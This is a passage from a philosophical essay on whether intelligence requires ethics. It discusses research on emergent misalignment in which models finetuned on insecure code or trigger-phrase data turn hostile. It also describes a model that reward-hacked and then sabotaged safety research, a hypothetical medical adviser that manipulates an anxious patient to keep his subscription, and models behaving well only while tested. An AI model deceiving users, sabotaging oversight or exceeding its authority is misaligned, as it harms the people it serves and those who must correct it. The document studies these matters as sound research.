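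They also trained other copies of the model to find out what had caused the change.

| Extra training | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none |
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | About 20% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user had requested for a class on security | Almost none |

The last row is the most informative. The model learned to write the same flawed code, but because the user wanted it, and its other answers stayed polite. So the flaws alone didn't change its other answers. The difference was whether it was deceiving someone. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so it hadn't just stopped following its safety training. In another test, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase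 appeared in a request and almost never otherwise.

Other researchers soon found the same effect with other kinds of training. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport, and up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. Researchers at OpenAI found the effect in a model they had rewarded for giving wrong answers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage research on AI safety. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider change, much as mentioning a class on security had done.

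Betley and colleagues counted only answers that made sense, so a model couldn't count as misaligned just because it produced nonsense. But one smaller model trained on insecure code gave coherent answers only about two thirds of the time, which left open whether the training had simply damaged it. Turner and colleagues' models were coherent 99 per cent of the time while giving far more misaligned answers. Coherence isn't the same as intelligence, and a model could lose some skill at mathematics without it showing in these answers. But these models could still follow a question, recall what Himmler did and write a fluent reply in his favour.

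The models therefore kept their ability while treating people much worse. This is what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect, although it doesn't prove the thesis, which covers almost every possible goal. It is also evidence against Heylighen's confidence that a model trained on human writing will give ethical answers by default. These models had already been trained on human writing, but a few thousand more examples were enough to make them give advice he thought they would practically never give.

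The results also show that the models' values were connected, since learning to hide flaws in code changed what they said about Nazis. One likely reason is that people who secretly sabotage a stranger's work are often malicious in other ways, and the models had been trained on a lot of text about such people. OpenAI's researchers found a pattern of activity inside their model that was strongest when it processed the words of villains, and that grew stronger after training on bad examples. They could restore the model's good behaviour with a few hundred good examples, even when these had little to do with the bad ones.

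Aristotle thought that a practically wise person has all the virtues, and something similar seems to be true of these models' vices. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis that goals can vary independently of intelligence, because the thesis leaves open whether goals depend on one another. But the pattern in the models suggests that some combinations of values are much easier to produce than others, at least in machines that learn from human writing. It may be possible to make a model that cheats programmers and is kind to everyone else, but Betley and colleagues didn't get one by training a model only to cheat programmers.

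## How should artificial systems be judged on each view?

Suppose a company sells an artificial medical adviser that gets the top score on every exam doctors take, including medical ethics. A retired bus driver sends it a photo of a mole. The mole is harmless, and telling him so would be enough. The adviser replies that the mole is very probably harmless, but that changes are easy to miss and he might like to send another photo on Thursday. On Thursday it asks about his blood pressure. It never says anything false. The company trained it partly on whether patients renewed their subscriptions, so it learned which small worries bring people back.

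The incentive in the imaginary adviser's case is common. Müller (2020) wrote in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that manipulating people's behaviour was becoming a core business model of the internet. Developers also train language models on people's ratings of their answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that, as a result, some models have begun to favour answers that please the raters over true ones, which researchers call sycophancy. An adviser could therefore learn to slant its answers without anybody at the company intending it.

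### What each view would measure

| View | What to measure | Verdict on the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation view | Whether knowledge grows because of it | Unimpressive until it discovers something |
| Performance view | How well it reaches its goals | Highly intelligent |
| Necessity claim | Whether it stands in ethical relations to others | Not intelligent, unless answerability is enough and it is answerable |
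| Origin claim | Whether its abilities came from relations with others | Unclear, since it learned from people's writing but nobody brought it up |
| Purpose claim | Whose good its intelligence serves | Intelligent, but someone is misusing its intelligence |
| Excellence claim | Whether its indifference makes it miss something | Less intelligent than it could be, if it does miss something |

Examiners already know the answers, so getting the top score in every exam adds nothing to human knowledge. On the accumulation view, the adviser would earn far more credit for finding out why a drug works in only some patients. Supporters of this view can also object to the shading, because it left the bus driver with a less accurate idea of his health than an honest reply would have. He will find that idea hard to correct because no single sentence was false. But if the same system discovered a cure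 for Alzheimer's disease, needlessly worrying a few thousand pensioners would hardly lower their judgment of it.

On the performance view, the adviser's exact score depends on its goal. Shading its advice is a small failure if the goal is healthy patients, but an achievement if the goal is renewals, since the adviser has to predict what will worry each patient enough to come back but not enough to see a doctor. Legg and Hutter would take the goal from whatever the company rewards, and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI has no domain in which shading would lower the score. A supporter of the performance view can still say that nobody should sell such an adviser.

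A defender of the excellence claim has to find something the adviser misses. She might say a good doctor would notice that the bus driver checks his mole six times a day, and would treat his anxiety. But the adviser also notices how often he checks, because anxious people are more likely to renew their subscriptions.

### Knowledge, conduct, care and answerability

A test of the adviser's ethics could cover what it knows about morality, how it behaves, whether it cares about patients, or whether it is answerable to them. A good result on one of these may be weak evidence about the others.

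The adviser knows a great deal about morality. If a student asks whether doctors may play on patients' fears, it explains clearly why they shouldn't. Then it goes back to the bus driver. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. He points out that people who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct route. A person can be bad at explaining reasons and still tend to do the right thing.

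Care is probably the hardest of the four to test. Testers could create a situation in which an honest answer would lose the adviser a subscription and nobody seems to be checking. But a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Even if it behaved well everywhere, it might only have learned that good behaviour earns reward. Engineers can look for patterns of activity inside a model, but finding a pattern that accompanies kind answers wouldn't prove that anything matters to the system.

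### What do language models know about morality?

*Language Model Moral Competence*, from MINT Research, observes that researchers disagree about how to judge artificial systems partly because they define moral competence differently. Many have only checked whether a model's verdicts match people's, a limitation that *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, aims to overcome. *Position* (2026) adds that most tests check whether a model shares people's values, and few check whether it can apply a moral norm to a particular case. Nearly everyone values patients' privacy, for example, but it's harder to say when a doctor may break a confidence to protect someone else.

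In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare moral judgement with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They therefore looked at reasoning as well as verdicts. Six language models and a group of ordinary people analysed 12 short cases from earlier research, and 590 other people compared the analyses in pairs. None of the models did worse than the ordinary people on any of five skills, including picking out what matters morally and noticing what further information would help.

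Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new cases, leaving out the loaded language that signals what matters and adding irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did worse than ordinary people at picking out the morally relevant features. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the skills. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at this, or perhaps the judges, who weren't philosophers, couldn't recognise it.

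Those models are now old, and Lazar reports a later experiment with 1,000 cases in which irrelevant details made little difference to capable models, though they badly confused a very small one. He says this skill seems basically solved for written cases, but allows that the test may be too easy to reveal remaining weaknesses. A written case already leaves out most of the details that a person in the situation would have to ignore.

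In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover. The models' open-ended analyses had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write lists, as the philosophers had, the models captured between 84 and 89 per cent of the points.

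They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' points were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. After they had these points rewritten, the average score for the models' original answers rose from 71 to 89 per cent, but AI models did both the rewriting and the marking. One very small model's lists covered 81 per cent of the points, though its open-ended answers scored only 54 per cent. Listing considerations may therefore take much less skill than deciding which of them should settle the matter.

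### Competence or imitation?

Language models are trained on much of what people have published about ethics, so a good answer may do little more than repeat it. Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, discussed this problem in a 2026 *Nature* road map for testing moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they call it the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them because of morally relevant considerations.

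One way to separate the two is to use cases that nobody has discussed before, and another is to change one detail at a time. In an example from UAB Reporter (2026), lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent judge should take the party into account and ignore the day. May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, but he says future ones might.

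A supporter of the performance view may argue that nothing is left to explain if a system gets all such variations right. A medical student also learns ethics from books, and we don't accuse her of imitation when she applies it sensibly to a patient whom no book describes. This seems a good reply as far as knowledge is concerned. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also describes a stronger sense of moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and denies that current models have it. Better answers to written cases wouldn't show that a model met this standard.

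### Do the answers fit together?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested something more basic. Suppose a model judges that upsetting bystanders is worse than betraying an ally, that betraying an ally is worse than destroying a shrine, and that destroying a shrine is worse than upsetting bystanders. If w is how wrong an act is, this would require:

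w(upsetting) > w(betraying) > w(destroying) > w(upsetting)

No numbers satisfy this, because the first would have to be greater than itself. So the model can't have reached its judgements by ranking the acts from most to least wrong.

Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of wrongs at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders. This produced 60 sets of choices.

| Result | Number |
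|---|---|
| Sets that fitted one ranking if at least half the model's choices on each pair had to follow it | 36 of 60 |
| Sets that fitted one ranking if at least 90 per cent had to follow it | 8 of 60 |
| Comparisons in which reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one | 26 of 30 |

When the researchers averaged each model's choices, four of the five appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, where most people in an earlier study had also put them. But for three of those four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The researchers measured each choice before the model could reason, so a model that reasons first might do better. People also change some moral judgements when the order of the options changes.

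*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested conduct in three simulated jobs. In one, which is close to the medical adviser's, a support agent has instructions to flag customers whose plan doesn't suit them, and is dealing with a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. The researchers worded the situation in five ways and raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension.

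They didn't decide in advance whether the agent should recommend the upgrade. They checked four things:

- Rewording the situation should leave the agent's choice unchanged.
- Raising the price should move the choice in only one direction, if it moves it at all.
- The agent should make much the same choice each time it faces the same situation.
- It shouldn't choose an option when everyone concerned prefers another and the rules permit it.

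None of the nine leading models behaved coherently across all three jobs. In one comparison, rewording alone changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points.

An adviser that worried every patient by just the right amount, however they worded their questions, could do very well on the first three checks. Libert and colleagues therefore treat coherence as a minimum that a system must reach before anyone can judge whether its values are good or bad. Lazar values coherence for a similar reason, since a model whose judgements shift with the wording gives answers that are a poor guide to what it will do in untested situations. In an experiment at his laboratory, the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, while a model without the usual further training scored 10 per cent.

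### Who answers to the bus driver?

If the bus driver finds out what the adviser has been doing, he may want an explanation, an apology and his money back. The company can return the money. The adviser can write an explanation and an apology in seconds, but it isn't obvious that the adviser owes him either one.

*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies three conditions for moral responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Dai accepts that one could argue language models meet all three, but she doubts they have the relevant control. The adviser may judge reassurance better than worry and still produce worry, because its training rewarded that. However, people don't choose their upbringing either, and we hold most adults responsible for what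 they do.

In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant respond to the common philosophical argument that a machine can't be responsible because it doesn't know what it's doing or can't properly control it. They argue that people have similar problems. Psychologists have found that we often act from causes we don't notice and invent reasons afterwards. We still hold one another responsible, and this helps make us more responsible. A woman whose friends complain that she is always late may start leaving home earlier.

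Vallor and Vierkant argue that mutual vulnerability is missing with AI. The woman listens to her friends because she could lose them, and they could lose her. The adviser can ruin the bus driver's sleep, but it loses nothing when he gets angry. Vallor and Vierkant also consider the people and institutions around a machine. Part of the remedy may therefore be to make the company more vulnerable to its patients, for example by making it easier for them to sue.

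This explains well why it seems pointless to blame the adviser. But vulnerability may not be necessary for answerability. A dictator with a loyal army may have nothing to fear from a farmer whose land he has taken, yet the farmer can rightly demand it back. Vallor and Vierkant could answer that the dictator depended on other people as a child and that others could still physically hurt him. But making the dictator safer doesn't seem to weaken the farmer's demand.

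Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that machines could become moral agents without being conscious. In her view, existing systems don't qualify, because they have no mental states, don't respond to moral reasons as such and lack moral understanding. She distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who are also responsible for what they do. A small child who bites his sister may illustrate the difference, since we can say he did something wrong without blaming him as we would an adult.

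The example of companies gives some support to the view that machines could be responsible. List and Pettit developed their conditions to work out whether organised groups can be responsible, and many people think a company can owe an apology even though it has no feelings apart from those of its members. If they are right, a lack of feelings might not rule out a machine either. But a company contains people who can feel ashamed or lose their jobs, and the adviser does not.

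Semler also argues that it's wrong to hand moral decisions to existing systems, even if their decisions are reliable. Suppose a hospital lets a program decide which of two patients gets the last bed. The program may pick the right patient, but in Semler's view something that ought to be a moral action has become mere behaviour. Pautasso (2025), in *Giustizia, responsabilità, singolarità. Riflessi etico-giuridici dell’intelligenza artificiale a partire da Emmanuel Levinas*, uses Levinas to make a similar objection to courts that rely on algorithms, which she thinks put efficiency ahead of the individual. The patient who doesn't get the bed can reasonably want someone to face her and explain why, though a tired doctor who follows a form without thinking doesn't give her much of an explanation either.

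### What the Vatican says machines lack

The Vatican's note of January 2025 said that AI couldn't currently replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. If moral discernment means picking out what matters in a written case and explaining why, the first claim is no longer convincing, because leading models captured most of the points on the philosophers' lists. If it also means keeping to the same judgement when somebody rewords the question, the experiments by Wasson and Libert support the claim, at least for the models they tested.

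The statement about relationships is harder to check. Many people feel attached to chatbots, and the bus driver may feel attached to the adviser, but feeling attached doesn't make a relationship authentic. If an authentic relationship requires both sides to have something to lose, Vallor and Vierkant's argument supports the Vatican.

The note also says that, of machines and human beings, only human beings are truly moral agents. Semler agrees about existing systems but thinks a better machine could qualify. The Vatican's reasons concern what a human person is, so a machine with perfect results on every test of knowledge and conduct wouldn't refute them.

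### How developers judge their systems

AI companies usually test a model's abilities separately from its behavior. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority. This fits the performance view, since a company can consider a model very intelligent and still refuse to release it. The next day OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A week later OpenAI published the 722 mathematical manuscripts, and mathematicians could check the proofs without knowing how the model that produced them treats people.

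Anthropic describes a different aim in its constitution for Claude, a document about the character it wants the model to have. The company says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to relying on strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We return to such a person because they do us good, not out of compulsion. The medical adviser fails this standard. The constitution is close to Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, in which good aims and good judgement develop together.

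Lazar suspects that this approach helped to make Anthropic's coding agents successful, because people could trust them with many kinds of work. He doesn't claim to have shown this, and better training in programming could also explain their success. His laboratory has more direct evidence about judgement. It asked models to help people get round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, and also made requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok helped with both. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between them, though they too refused some harmless requests.

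Good judgement on such requests doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere, and emergent misalignment shows how easily further training can make a model behave badly. Another question is who decides what good judgement is. *Governing AI through character* points out that Claude is meant to use discretion, which includes disagreeing and refusing harmful requests, but that other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment. Anthropic makes many of its moral choices earlier, when it selects principles, examples and thresholds. A hospital trains its doctors in a similar way, but doctors can resign and complain to a newspaper.

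### Does anyone owe the adviser anything?

We can decide that a system is intelligent without deciding that we owe it anything. IBM did Deep Blue no wrong by retiring it. We owe a newborn a great deal, even though she can't play chess. Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly, from moral patients, whose interests count for their own sake.

Most philosophers who ask whether a machine is a moral patient look for a property such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh object that we can't reliably check for such properties in a machine. They think moral standing arises from relations and social practices instead. Gunkel draws on Levinas, who held that we respond to another person before we know what she is. On their view, a family that treats an old robot as one of its members helps give the robot moral standing, even without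 proof that it has an inner life.

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) extend this approach to chatbots. They propose that companies assess the relationships their systems create, and that moral consideration should come in degrees. They don't claim that any current system is conscious. Their examples include the companion app Replika, whose users grieved when the company changed the app's personality, and a family's lawsuit against Character.ai after the death of a fourteen-year-old who had spent long periods talking to its chatbot.

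These examples give companies good reason to assess relationships, but the victims in both are people. A company that suddenly changes a companion app may wrong the users who depend on it without wronging the app. The medical adviser strengthens its relationship with patients by worrying them, so if relationships alone gave it standing, we would owe it more the better it manipulated us. Pasandi and Pasandi also consider what a system is capable of, which may reduce this problem, but then standing again depends partly on the system's properties.

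Parisa Moosavi argues that intelligent machines won't become moral patients because machine learning doesn't bring them any closer to having a good of their own. Damaging a clock, for example, isn't bad for the clock itself. Other critics worry about what the relational approach implies for people. If moral standing depends on how others treat someone, a man whose whole village despises him seems to have less of it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can reply that the villagers ought to relate to him differently. But the obvious reason they ought to is that he can suffer, which is a property he has however they treat him.

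### Would an ethical test exclude people?

An ethical test of intelligence could give the wrong result for some people. A baby knows nothing about morality. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to say why he hit his nurse, and nobody can rightly demand an apology from him. A test of empathy might mark down conscientious autistic people. A test written in one country might also fail people from another country with different customs.

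Defenders of the excellence claim can reply that they never said these people lack intelligence. On their view, an ethical test measures how complete someone's intelligence is, much as a music examination measures how well someone plays. The necessity claim is harder to defend. If it requires good conduct, it implies that a brilliant and cruel surgeon isn't intelligent. If it requires answerability, it implies the same about a man with dementia who can still do crosswords. A defender could say that he is answerable to some extent, since his wife may still ask him not to shout and he may say sorry. This is often true of people with dementia, but not always.

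Another reply is to separate the result of the test from what we owe people. Semler's distinction between agents and patients allows this, because the man with dementia can be a patient even if he isn't a responsible agent. Levinas's idea of a face that shows need also includes both him and the baby. But Lazar says that on nearly any plausible account, being a person, meaning someone who can make claims against others in her own right, requires some competence in recognising and acting on reasons. A baby wouldn't be a person in this sense, which many people will find hard to accept, though her interests would still count.

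The Vatican avoids this conclusion because it treats intelligence and dignity as part of human nature. But if a being's nature determines whether it is intelligent, machines seem to be ruled out, and a test of the medical adviser's ethics would show only how it behaves.

Defenders of an ethical test can also point out that performance tests exclude people. A woman who can no longer form new memories would score zero in one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, yet nobody thinks she has lost any rights. This answer is fair if people treat the score only as a measure of ability. But courts sometimes use intelligence tests to help decide whether someone may manage their own money. If those tests included ethics, someone could lose control of their savings because an examiner disapproved of how they treat their sister.
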